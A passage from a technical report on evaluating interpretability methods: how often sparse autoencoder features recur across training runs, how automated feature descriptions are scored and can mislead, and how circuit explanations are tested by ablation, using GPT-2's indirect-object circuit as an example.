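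SAEs can recover the right features and still learn somewhat different features from one run to the next. Song and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial data made from 80 known features. SAEs with room for 160 features recovered the true ones with an average similarity of 0.95, but the average similarity between runs (PW-MCC) was only 0.77. They attribute this to the spare capacity, which fills up with near-copies of the true features that differ between runs. Part of the gap also arises because the 0.95 covers the 80 best-matching features, while the 0.77 covers all 160. A PW-MCC threshold of 0.8 would reject these SAEs even though they recovered the true features very well.

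Conversely, if k is too low, every run is under the same pressure to mix concepts, so the runs may agree on features that are wrong. Song and colleagues say that high agreement with poor reconstruction is a warning sign of this, and that consistency can't replace a test of faithfulness.

### How often a single feature reappears

Two runs show only whether a feature recurred once. To estimate how often each feature recurs, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and k = 64. They took the features of one SAE and counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a match at 0.7:

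reappearance probability = number of SAEs with a match / 95

They call a feature stable if it has a match in at least 91 of the 95 SAEs it is compared with (a threshold of 0.95), and unstable if it has a match in at most 4 (a threshold of 0.05). For this configuration, they report that 45% of features are stable and 8% unstable in one set of results, and 52% stable and 10% unstable in another. In both sets, more than a third of the features are neither.

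These shares depend on the cut-off. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised it, the stable share fell and the unstable share rose for every SAE design they tested, but the ranking of the designs stayed the same. A comparison between designs can therefore hold at different cut-offs, but a requirement such as "no more than 10% unstable" needs to specify the cut-off.

Removing unstable features usually does little damage. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off random groups of features and measured the effect on the reconstruction and on the model's next-token prediction. They removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, to compensate for the unstable ones activating less often, but removing the unstable ones still did much less damage. Unstable features also had lower detection scores and often responded to fragments of spelling, such as words that begin with "Tro".

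This is an average effect, though. A rare feature contributes little to the reconstruction because it is seldom active, but an auditor looking for a rare behaviour may need that feature.

Some features remain unstable even with better training. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell and then levelled off at about 8%. Increasing the number of features had inconsistent effects. Going from 16,384 to 65,536 features reduced the unstable share from 22% to 9% on layer 4 of GPT-2, but increased it from 6% to 47% on layer 7 of Pythia-160M. Pass marks therefore can't be based on SAE size alone.

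### Why the studies disagree about TopK

Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs the most consistent of seven designs. But Paulo and Belrose, and later Gerasimov and colleagues, found them less stable than ReLU SAEs, which use a penalty on activations instead of a fixed k to enforce sparsity.

| Study | Model | Score | TopK | ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M | PW-MCC | 0.82 | 0.47 |
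| Song and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | PW-MCC | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | Share of stable features | 52% | 81% |

One reason is that Song and colleagues trained each SAE design at several sparsity settings and kept the setting with the highest PW-MCC. For TopK on Pythia-160M, this was k = 20, the lowest value they tried. Their ranking therefore compares designs at their most consistent settings, which can differ in sparsity. Paulo and Belrose compared designs at the same sparsity, and the figures from Gerasimov and colleagues in the table come from SAEs with similar L0 values, 64 and 62.

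Dead features, which almost never activate, are another reason. PW-MCC includes them in the average, and the ReLU SAEs that Song and colleagues trained had many. For example, if 40% of an SAE's features were dead and matched at 0.1, while the others matched at 0.72, the average would be 0.47. Dead features would also lower the share of stable features, because they would fall below a cut-off of 0.7. But Gerasimov and colleagues used an extra training term that revives dead features, so their SAEs probably had fewer of them.

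The studies also used different models, layers and amounts of training data, so nobody can say how much each difference contributed. Computing both scores on the same SAEs, with and without the dead features, would help to answer that question.

The higher stability of ReLU SAEs involves a tradeoff, shown in the table below with results for GPT-2 from Gerasimov and colleagues. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces. JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate activation threshold for each feature.

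| Design | L0 | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |

Only the ReLU SAEs would meet a limit of 1% on unstable features, but they reconstruct the activations less well. The ReLU SAE needs almost three times as many active features to get close to the explained variance of TopK at an L0 of 32. JumpReLU reconstructs the activations nearly as well as TopK at an L0 of 64, with about a third as many unstable features.

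Training several SAEs and combining them may avoid the compromise. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of many runs, removed duplicates, built a new SAE from the 16,384 that recurred most often, and trained it briefly. The resulting SAE had few unstable features and almost the same explained variance as an ordinary TopK SAE. It did slightly better on two SAEBench measures and slightly worse on two others. This method requires training all the source SAEs first.

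### Whether to test the feature or the subspace

Two SAEs can disagree about every feature in a region and still agree about the region. Suppose one run learns three features along three perpendicular axes, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Another run learns these three:

- (2, −1, 2) / 3
- (2, 2, −1) / 3
- (−1, 2, 2) / 3

These also have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The highest similarity between features from the two runs is 2/3, or about 0.67. Both sets span the same three-dimensional space, yet none of the features recur at a cut-off of 0.7, and all of them do at 0.65.

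Gerasimov and colleagues argue that many unstable features are of this kind. They found that the unstable features of one SAE did not recur individually in another, but the subspace they spanned did. The main directions of that subspace accounted for the second SAE's unstable features almost as well as the second SAE's own main directions did.

They also showed that this can happen in artificial data. They used 100 true features in a 32-dimensional space and confined 20 of them to a two-dimensional plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run. The 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the plane itself matched across runs much better than chance.

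Gerasimov and colleagues say this evidence shows a possible mechanism, not that every unstable feature arises this way. The subspace in GPT-2 is also large. Its effective dimension, a measure of how many directions the features use, was about 450 to 500 out of 768. A random direction would have around 60% of its squared length inside a subspace of that size. A requirement that "the subspace recurs" could therefore be very easy to meet, so a subspace test needs a null baseline at least as much as a feature test does.

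Whether a feature or only its subspace must recur depends on the claim. If a researcher says a layer contains information about rivers, it's enough for the same subspace to recur, because how an SAE divides it doesn't affect the claim. If she says the model has a separate feature for rivers, or plans to switch that feature off, the feature itself must recur. A subspace is also harder to use, because nobody can write a short description of several hundred dimensions.

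Sparsity could help decide whether a division is arbitrary. In the example with three axes, representing an activation along one axis takes one feature from the first run but all three from the second. If real activations mostly lie along the axes, the first set is sparser and training should favour it, so an SAE that doesn't find it has failed. If activations are spread evenly through the space, no set is better than another, and there is little reason to require the same set in every run.

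### What chance would produce

The similarity expected from random directions depends on the number of dimensions. In one of Song and colleagues' artificial experiments, with 80 learned features in only 20 dimensions, two runs had a PW-MCC of 0.62. The closest of 80 random directions to a given feature would have an absolute similarity of about 0.55, or slightly less if the matches must be one-to-one. For SAEs with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, a score of 0.62 would be far above chance, but a threshold on the raw score would not distinguish the two cases.

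Comparison with chance can change the assessment of an SAE. For the SAEs described earlier, which seemed fully trained based on their reconstruction, *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that the similarity between decoder directions was within 1.5% of the random baseline. Longer training raised the agreement between directions, but agreement on when the features activate and what they do lagged behind, so similar directions are not enough to show that two features behave alike.

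Random directions are an easy baseline to beat, because the features of a real SAE aren't spread evenly. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) used a stricter baseline for SAEs with 8,192 features on Pythia-70M. They randomly rotated all the features of one SAE together, which preserves the angles between them but destroys any correspondence with the other run. No rotated feature reached a similarity of 0.7, so clusters of similar features alone don't produce matches at this cut-off.

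Lim and colleagues also tested whether the similarity cut-off of 0.7 was too strict for some SAEs. At k = 64, about 64% of the features matched in both other runs, but at k = 256 only 3.4% did. Most of the features at k = 256 were dead, but even among the live ones only about 16% matched. They then replaced 0.7 with a separate cut-off for each k, set at the similarity that only 5% of comparisons with random other features exceed. This raised the share of matches at k = 256 to between 12.6% and 15%, still far below the 66% to 84% at k = 64 and k = 128. The choice of cut-off therefore does not fully explain the instability at k = 256.

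Gerasimov and colleagues changed the language model instead of the SAE. When they trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features collapsed across a wide range of cut-offs. Descriptions of these features could still get high detection scores, so judging the features by their descriptions alone would have missed this instability.

### Predicting recurrence from one run

Retraining an SAE many times takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues looked for signs in a single run that a feature would recur in others. The best sign was neighbour crowding, the average similarity between a feature and its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE. Crowded features recurred more, although the researchers had expected isolated features to recur most because every run would have to learn them.

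AUROC measures how well such a sign predicts stability. It is the chance that a randomly chosen stable feature scores higher than a randomly chosen unstable one. A useless predictor gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. At k = 64, crowding alone got 0.816 and activation frequency alone got 0.610. A classifier that combined these with four other statistics got 0.869.

The stable features recur as individual features, and false matches don't explain the effect of crowding. In a crowded region, a feature might match a nearby direction in the other run that isn't its counterpart, so Lim and colleagues compared when the two features activate. The typical correlation between a stable feature and its best match was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the next-best match, and agreement was highest in the most crowded regions. These results are compatible with the subspace explanation of Gerasimov and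 colleagues, which concerns the features that don't recur.

The classifier also worked on other models. After training on Pythia-70M, it scored 0.819 on Pythia-410M, where a classifier trained on that model's own data scored 0.831. On GPT-2 it scored 0.772 with the statistics rescaled to suit that model, but without rescaling it scored 0.414, which is worse than guessing.

An AUROC of 0.87 is high enough for deciding which features to examine first, but too low for certifying a feature that an important claim depends on. The figure also excludes features that matched in only one of the other two runs, which are presumably the hardest to classify.

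### What a requirement would have to specify

A claim about one feature depends more on whether that feature recurs than on what share of all features do. If a feature recurs in all of five retrained SAEs, we can be 95% confident that its probability of reappearing is at least 55%, because 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. To show with the same confidence that the probability is at least 90%, the feature would have to recur in 29 out of 29 retrained SAEs. Song and colleagues needed less than two days on one graphics processor for each of their SAEs, so 29 runs are feasible for a small model, but probably not for the largest ones.

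A claim that a feature is stable is much weaker when it rests on only a few runs. Lim and colleagues call a feature stable if it recurs in both of two other SAEs. A feature with a reappearance probability of 80% would pass that test 64% of the time, but it would fall short of the 95% that Gerasimov and colleagues require.

The requirement must also specify what changes between runs. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all kept the training data and its order the same across runs, which Lim and colleagues note probably makes features easier to match. Using the same seed makes matching easier still. According to Paulo and Belrose, Google DeepMind used one seed for every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection, so similarities between features from different layers may partly reflect the SAEs' shared initialization.

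Exploratory work can rely on a single SAE. A researcher who presents a feature as evidence that a model is safe should show that it recurs with new seeds and a new data order, and that the matched features activate on the same text. If the feature fails that test, she can check whether the subspace recurs, but this would support only a weaker claim. If she finds no feature for a dangerous behaviour in any run, that is poor evidence that the model lacks it, because SAEs learn rare features least reliably.

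## How detailed and exact a feature description must be

Readers learn nothing from a feature, even one that recurs in every training run, until someone describes it. The description can be too broad, such as "geography" for a feature that is active on the names of European rivers, or too narrow, such as "the Danube". Anyone who sets an acceptance threshold for descriptions needs a score that falls for both kinds of error, and has to decide how much of each is acceptable for the intended use.

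### How a language model writes a description

Nobody can describe millions of features by hand. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 instead. For each of the 307,200 neurons (single units of the network) they studied in GPT-2, they showed GPT-4 excerpts that strongly activate the neuron and asked what the excerpts had in common.

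Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built a similar system for SAE features. It works in three steps:

1. It runs 10 million tokens of text through the model and records where each feature is active.
2. For each feature it picks 40 activating excerpts of 32 tokens, marks the activating tokens and notes how strong each activation is.
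3. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, reads the excerpts and writes a short description.

Describing a million features this way would cost about $200. Features that depend on more than 32 tokens of context will probably get poor descriptions.

The second step already affects how broad the description will be. When Paulo and colleagues picked only the strongest activations, the descriptions were concise and specific but missed many weaker ones. When they sampled from the whole range, the descriptions covered more but were sometimes too broad to be informative. Descriptions from the broader sample scored better on average in a test that drew its activating texts equally from each tenth of the activation range. A test using only the strongest activations would not have shown that the narrow descriptions missed weaker ones.

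### What each score rewards

Researchers score a description by giving it to a second language model, the judge, and measuring how well the judge predicts the feature's behaviour on other texts. The main methods give the judge different tasks.

| Score | The judge's task | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predict how strongly each token activates the feature | Predictions that rise and fall with the real activations |
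| Detection | Say whether a whole text activates the feature | Naming the right kind of text, even if the exact token is unclear |
| Fuzzing | Say whether someone has marked the right tokens in a text | Naming the right tokens, even if the context is missing |
| Intervention | Judge how well the description fits text the model writes while someone alters the feature | Naming the feature's effect on the output |

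Bills and colleagues introduced the simulation score, and Paulo and colleagues introduced the other three scores. Suppose a feature is active on the word "the", but only in court documents. The description "the word 'the'" could score well on fuzzing but badly on detection, because almost every English text contains the word. The description "court documents" could score well on detection but badly on fuzzing. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using more than one score.

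Human ratings of 81 descriptions had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores. With Llama 70B as the judge, scoring 100,000 features costs about $590 by detection, about $680 by fuzzing and at least $3,600 by simulation.

Intervention scoring measures how much more probable the description becomes once the judge has read the altered text:

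score = average of log P(description | altered text) − average of log P(description | normal text)

Comparisons need alterations of equal strength, because a very strong one can force the model to repeat a single word, which anyone could describe.

Some features are much easier to describe by their effect on the output than by the inputs that activate them. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes the model produce words about reputation but has no simple pattern in its inputs, and its detection score was only 0.6. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) argues that anyone who wants to steer a model needs descriptions based on outputs. It tests descriptions against both the inputs that activate a feature and the feature's effect on the output. Combining input-based and output-based methods gave the best results on both tests.

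### How a score of 0.95 can hide a bad description

Suppose a feature is active on citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model describes it as "legal text". A team tests the description on 100 texts that activate the feature and 100 random texts that don't. The judge picks out all of the first group but wrongly flags 10 of the second. It classifies 190 of the 200 texts correctly, so the detection score is 0.95.

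In ordinary text, however, the feature is rare. If it is active in 0.2% of texts, 200 texts in a collection of 100,000 activate it. The judge would flag all 200, plus a tenth of the other 99,800, or 9,980 texts. Only about 2% of the 10,180 flagged texts would activate the feature.

Two standard measures separate the errors. Recall is the share of activating texts that the description covers, which is 100% here. Precision is the share of the texts it covers that activate the feature. If p is the share of all texts that activate the feature, r the recall and f the share of other texts wrongly flagged, then

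precision = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

If a feature activates on 0.2% of texts (p = 0.002), and its description matches all of those texts (r = 1) and 10% of the others (f = 0.1), precision is 2%. Reporting precision doesn't help if the team calculates it on the test set, where half the texts activate the feature and precision is therefore 100/110, or 91%.

The choice of non-activating texts also matters. Suppose the judge flags every legal text, whether or not it cites the Supreme Court.

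| The 100 non-activating texts | Wrongly flagged | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Random texts | 10 | 0.95 |
| 50 random texts and 50 legal texts | 55 | 0.725 |
| Legal texts only | 100 | 0.50 |

The description "Legal text" would pass a threshold of 0.7 in the first two tests but score no better than chance in the third, while "Citations of US Supreme Court cases" should score close to 1 in all three. Anyone who publishes a threshold therefore needs to say where the non-activating texts come from. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that researchers need better ways of choosing these texts.

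Even a description with a perfect score on this test can have low precision. If the judge flags none of 100 random texts, the true rate of wrong flags could still be as high as 3% (at 95% confidence), and precision could be as low as 6%. For at least half of the flagged texts to activate the feature, the rate of wrong flags has to be 0.2% or lower, and showing that takes about 1,500 random texts with no wrong flags. It usually takes less work to start from the description, collect texts that fit it and count how many activate the feature. Here, a few dozen assorted legal texts would be enough to reveal the problem.

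### What pass marks of 0.7 and 0.8 would admit

Paulo and Belrose scored the descriptions of all the features in two of their SAEs for Pythia-160M, using 100 activating and 100 non-activating texts for each. The mean detection score was 0.72. A quarter of the descriptions scored below 0.62 and a quarter above 0.80.

A pass mark of 0.8 would therefore admit about a quarter of the descriptions, or some 8,000 of the 32,768 in each SAE. A mark of 0.7 would admit roughly half, assuming the scores are spread fairly evenly between the quartiles. These shares show how strict each mark is in practice, but the descriptions that pass can still have very different faults:

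| Detection score | Activating texts caught | Other texts wrongly flagged | Precision if 0.2% of texts activate the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 100 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.5% |
| 0.8 | 60 of 100 | 0 of 100 | Unclear, but possibly high |
| 0.7 | 100 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.3% |
| 0.7 | 40 of 100 | 0 of 100 | Unclear, but possibly high |

A description that scores 0.8 may also match a large part of ordinary text, or it may miss two in five of the feature's activations. A team could avoid this ambiguity by setting separate limits for the false positive and false negative rates.

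A high score also doesn't show that a feature will recur in another SAE. One feature that Paulo and Belrose couldn't match in a second SAE had the description "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations" and a score of 0.865. The closest feature there had a similarity of only 0.10 and concerned fragments inside longer words. Another unmatched feature, for words common in formal and legal language, scored 0.91. Paulo and Belrose picked these examples because their scores were high, and most features with poor matches had low or average scores. Features that appeared in more of their SAEs also tended to have better descriptions.

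Gerasimov and colleagues found lower detection scores for unstable features, which fits this tendency. Perfect scores were about 4.5 times as common among stable features as among unstable ones. The wording of the descriptions also reflects the unstable features' focus on spelling. Among descriptions that scored above 0.7, "substring" appeared in 39% of those for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones. GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy from their descriptions alone.

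But a perfect score in that study means 14 correct answers out of 14. Two texts came from the feature's strongest activations, ten came from a sample weighted towards strong activations, and two were random. If the first twelve all activate the feature and the two random ones don't, a description so broad that it fits every text scores 12/14, or 0.86, and passes both marks. If the study had instead used ten random texts that don't activate the feature and four that do, answering "no" every time would score 0.71.

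A score based on only 14 texts also depends heavily on chance. If the judge has a 75% chance of being right about each text, the description should fail a threshold of 0.8, but it would pass 28% of the time with 14 texts and about 6% of the time with 200.

### How often high-scoring descriptions are wrong

OpenAI reported that over 1,000 GPT-2 neurons had descriptions with a simulation score of at least 0.8. It took this score to mean that a description explained most of the neuron's strongest activations. The vast majority of descriptions scored poorly.

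Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, audited 300 neurons from the group above 0.8. For each description, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit it and put them into sentences. They also collected real texts that activated the neuron and checked whether the description covered them. On average, the neuron was active on 64% of the examples that fit its description (precision of 0.64), and the description covered half of the texts that activated the neuron (recall of 0.50).

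For instance, one neuron described as "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

These descriptions could score 0.8 because each simulation score came from ten excerpts, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five random ones. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000" but is described as "year 2000 and 2001". The error can affect the score only if one of the five random excerpts contains "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand does, the chance of that is about 0.5%, so the wrong description will almost always get the same score as the right one.

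Among the descriptions with simulation scores above 0.8, those with higher scores were not more accurate. The correlation between simulation score and F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was −0.1. This result covers a narrow range of scores, so simulation scores could still distinguish very bad descriptions from good ones, but it doesn't support raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9.

Huang and colleagues also tested the neurons' effect on the model. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model should answer 2024. If a set of neurons represents the year, copying their activations from a sentence about 2000 should change the answer to 2001. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their GPT-4 descriptions had about as much effect as randomly chosen ones. Neurons chosen because their activations tracked the relevant words had a much larger effect, so the tasks could show one.

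These results are for individual neurons, which often respond to several unrelated things, and for descriptions that GPT-4 wrote in 2023. SAE features may well do better, since Paulo and colleagues found that they scored much higher than neurons. They also responded to the sampling problem by testing every description on many non-activating texts, but those texts were still largely unrelated to the description, so the "legal text" problem remains.

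### Which scores fall when a description is too broad

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, devised two tests of the scores used to evaluate neuron descriptions. Both start with the correct labels for a neuron, which mark whether the concept is present in each input. One test removes half of the positive labels at random, as if the description were too narrow. The other adds random positive labels until there are twice as many, as if the description were too broad. A sound score should fall in both tests.

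They ran the tests on vision and language models. The table shows how often a selection of the scores fell by more than 0.001.

| Score | Fell when the labels were too narrow | Fell when the labels were too broad |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% |
| AUROC | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| Correlation, strongest and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% |
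| Correlation, random inputs only | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |

Only five of the 18 scores examined passed: F1, correlation on random inputs, cosine similarity, the area under the precision-recall curve, and the intersection over union of the labelled and activating inputs. Passing is a minimum requirement and doesn't show that a score is good.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on activating inputs and the accuracy on non-activating inputs. A detection score based on 100 texts of each kind is a balanced accuracy, so this result applies to it. The reason is again that features are rarely active. If a feature is active in 0.2% of texts and its description covers all of those plus an equal number of others, the description wrongly flags about 0.2% of the non-activating texts. An exact description would score 1 on balanced accuracy, precision and F1, while this broader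 one scores 0.999, 0.5 and 0.67. No practical pass mark for detection could separate the two descriptions.

Balanced accuracy did better in a second experiment, which used neurons with known functions, such as those in the final layer of an image classifier. Oikarinen and colleagues tested how well each score ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones, with 1 being a perfect ranking. Balanced accuracy got 0.80, close to F1's 0.81, while correlation on random inputs did best with 0.88. Many of the incorrect descriptions belonged to other neurons, so they were often quite different from the correct one. A detection score can therefore still help weed out plainly wrong descriptions, even though it is a poor test of whether a roughly correct one is too broad.

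The better scores take a lot of computation for rare features. If a feature activates on 0.2% of texts, a random sample would need about 50,000 texts to include 100 that activate it, so researchers add activating texts to the sample.

### Good descriptions of an untrained network

A feature can also have an accurate description but have nothing to do with what the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. They had a language model describe 100 features from each SAE and scored the descriptions, mainly by fuzzing.

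For the largest model, the trained and random versions had overlapping scores. A control version, in which each word got a new random representation every time it appeared, scored close to chance. So the scores depend on some regularity in the network, but random weights preserve enough of it to produce that overlap.

Heap and colleagues suggest that the regularity comes from language itself. Most words are rare, and a random network still turns the same word into similar activations each time, so an SAE can learn a feature for a single word and a language model can describe it correctly. Heap and colleagues tested this by measuring how widely each feature's activation spread across different tokens. In the trained models the spread increased in later layers, as expected if features became more abstract. In the random models it was usually lower and didn't increase in this way.

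Earlier work by Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, however, found that description scores clearly separated trained single-layer networks from random ones, and Heap and colleagues also saw a larger gap in small models. Heap and colleagues object to using a high average score as evidence that an SAE has found learned computations, but they don't claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models. Gerasimov and colleagues' results on a GPT-2 with random weights, described earlier, also support this objection.

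A team could use the random network's average score as the null baseline for an SAE's average. The baseline is harder to interpret for a single feature, because a trained model may also have real features for single words.

### Whether the same feature would pass twice

In July 2026, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested how much description scores depend on choices that have nothing to do with the feature. They scored about 250 features from each of two models, changing one choice at a time. Their measure of reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. It is 1 if every feature gets the same score each time and around 0 if the scores are essentially noise. They regard anything below 0.5 as poor. These are the results for detection:

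| What changed | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw of activating texts | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Collection the texts came from | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Model that wrote the description | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Wording of the description | 0.82 | 0.93 |

Rewording a description or using another model to write it changed the scores relatively little, but drawing new texts changed them a great deal. If scores follow a normal distribution and the reliability is 0.18, a feature in the top quarter on one draw has only about a 33% chance of being in the top quarter on the next, compared with 25% by luck. A pass mark of 0.8 would admit the top quarter of features in the data from Paulo and Belrose. Larger samples of texts should reduce the noise, so a test that uses them may give more consistent results.

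Some of the variation between collections may be legitimate, since a feature for programming terms should behave differently on computer code than on Wikipedia. But the results also differed between two collections of general web text, where differences in content are a much less convincing explanation.

Average scores were far steadier. The mean detection score on Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text. An acceptance threshold for an SAE's average is therefore easier to defend than one for each feature. But people who want to monitor or switch off a feature need to know about that feature, so they should score it on several draws and report the spread.

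Van der Ben and colleagues found detection the most stable of the four scores they examined, and they advise against relying on fuzzing alone. When they reworded the descriptions, the reliability of fuzzing was only about 0.25, which suggests that the judge was reacting to the wording. However, fuzzing agreed best with human ratings in the study by Paulo and colleagues. The two studies used different judges and features, which could explain the differing results. Until this is resolved, a high fuzzing score is weak evidence on its own.

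Differences between SAE designs affected the scores less than these choices combined. If one team's SAE averages 0.75 and another team's averages 0.72, the gap may come only from a difference in the texts they used.

### What different readers need

How well "legal text" describes the Supreme Court feature depends on what the reader wants to infer. The description has 100% recall, so a reader who sees that the feature is active can always correctly conclude that the text is legal. But its precision is low, so expecting the feature to be active on a given legal text will usually be wrong.

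A broad label therefore suits someone skimming thousands of features. They need high recall, so that the label doesn't leave out something the feature responds to, but they can accept low precision.

Knowing exactly what triggers a feature matters more if a company wants to use it as an alarm. Suppose the description is "instructions for making explosives", but the feature activates only on instructions in English. Every alarm would be correct, but the company would miss the same instructions in French. To catch this problem, it should set a threshold for the description's precision, which is the share of texts matching the description that activate the feature, and test it with examples in other languages and styles. If false alarms are the main worry, it should set the threshold for the description's recall, which is the share of the feature's activations that the description covers.

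Switching a feature off requires a description of its effect as well as its input. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. It might cause the model to begin the next word with a capital letter, or it might count sentences. "Full stops" describes the input exactly in both cases, but removing the neuron would have quite different consequences.

For some features, the right description is a list. In an invented example, 60% of a feature's activations are on river names, 30% on words for money and 10% on other things. If neither description below ever covers a text wrongly, "names of rivers" has a recall of 60% and a detection score of 0.80, while "names of rivers, or words for money" has a recall of 90% and a score of 0.95. A pass mark of 0.8 would accept the shorter description, and its reader would not learn about the second meaning. Oikarinen and colleagues would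 count the shorter description as too narrow.

But Paulo and colleagues consider shorter descriptions generally more useful, although none of their scores accounts for length. A description that lists several things can also be a sign that the SAE has mixed several concepts in one feature, in which case the description is right and the problem is the feature. One description in the study by Gerasimov and colleagues covers words starting with "Rum", "mist" and "of". It scored above 0.7, but it's hard to see a use for that feature.

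Vague wording makes descriptions harder to check. Huang and colleagues found the phrase "related to" in more than 30% of the neuron descriptions. If a neuron is described as responding to "pizza and related food items", it is unclear whether it should be active on "mozzarella" or "lasagne". Another description, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", leaves it unclear whether question marks count. Two judges could score the same description differently because they interpret it differently.

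Huang and colleagues suggest using a more formal language, such as a programming language, where the stakes are high. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) moves in that direction by describing features in a structured language instead of free text. This should make it clearer what a description covers, but people may need training to read it, so it would suit engineers better than the public. The evaluation still compares 50 activating texts with 50 random ones, so a precisely worded description could pass even if it is much too broad.

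## How much of the model's behaviour an explanation must reproduce

Unlike a feature description, which covers one part of a model, a circuit is a claim that many parts together produce a behaviour. Researchers test this claim by disabling everything outside the circuit and measuring how much of the behaviour remains. The result is usually a percentage, so a team that wants to accept or reject circuits needs a pass mark. But the percentage depends heavily on how researchers disable the rest of the model, so they have to choose a method before setting the pass mark.

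### Disabling everything outside the circuit

Researchers can't simply delete a component, because later components still need an input from it. They replace its output with something uninformative, which they call ablation. Three replacements are common:

- Zero ablation sets the output to zero.
- Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of texts.
- Resample ablation uses its output on a different text, such as the same sentence with other names.

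Zero ablation removes everything a component contributes, including information that is the same for every text. Other components may rely on that information, so removing it can disrupt the whole model. Mean and resample ablation remove only what varies between texts.

Researchers also choose whether to ablate nodes or edges. If they ablate a node, such as an attention head, every later component receives the replacement output. If they ablate an edge, which connects two components, only the component at the end of that edge receives it.

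### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2

The best-known circuit produces the behaviour in the earlier example, in which John gives someone a drink and the model names Mary. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced this behaviour in GPT-2 small to 26 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others steer attention away from it, and a third group copies the remaining name to the output.

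Wang and colleagues scored the behaviour by the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John". The full model averaged 3.56. They then replaced the output of every attention head outside the circuit with its average output on similar sentences about three unrelated people. The score fell by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the behaviour. This figure covers only the attention heads, because the MLP layers, the model's other main components, kept working normally. When they knocked out all the MLP layers after the first, the model couldn't do the task.

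Wang and colleagues call this first test faithfulness, and add two more because a circuit can pass it while missing important parts. Suppose a model has two identical chains of components, and either one is enough for the task. A circuit with only the first chain reproduces the behaviour perfectly but leaves out half the mechanism.

Their completeness test finds such gaps by removing the same set of components K from both the circuit C and the full model M. If F is the average score, the difference should be small for every K in the circuit:

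incompleteness = | F(C without K) − F(M without K) |

In the example, let K be the first chain. Removing it leaves the circuit empty, so the circuit fails. The model still works because of the second chain, so the difference is large.

Minimality is the requirement that every component matter. This also needs care, because removing one component from a circuit with both chains changes nothing. A component v therefore counts as necessary if there is some set K whose removal makes v important:

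minimality score = | F(C without K and v) − F(C without K) |

If K is the second chain, removing any component of the first one now breaks the circuit.

GPT-2 has backups of this kind. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the heads that copy the name, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. Wang and colleagues included eight of these backup heads in their circuit.

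The full circuit did well on most completeness checks, with small differences when K was a random set or a whole class of heads. But a search that added heads to K one at a time to maximise the difference found sets with an incompleteness of 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original score. The match with the 87% that the circuit recovered is a coincidence. For minimality, every head changed the score by at least 1% of the original, given a suitable K.

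They also tested a smaller circuit without the backup heads and without two heads that make the correct answer less likely. Its score was within 0.1 (about 3%) of the full model's. A 90% pass mark for faithfulness would accept this smaller circuit and reject the 26-head one, even though the smaller circuit did clearly worse on the random and whole-class completeness checks. A team that measures only how much behaviour a circuit reproduces may well choose the less complete explanation.

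### How the same circuit can pass and fail

Many papers measure the behaviour recovered on a scale where 0% is the score of the fully ablated model and 100% is the score of the normal one:

recovered = (circuit − fully ablated) / (full model − fully ablated)

In an invented example, the full model scores 4.0 and the circuit alone scores 3.6. The table shows the result for two possible scores of the fully ablated model.

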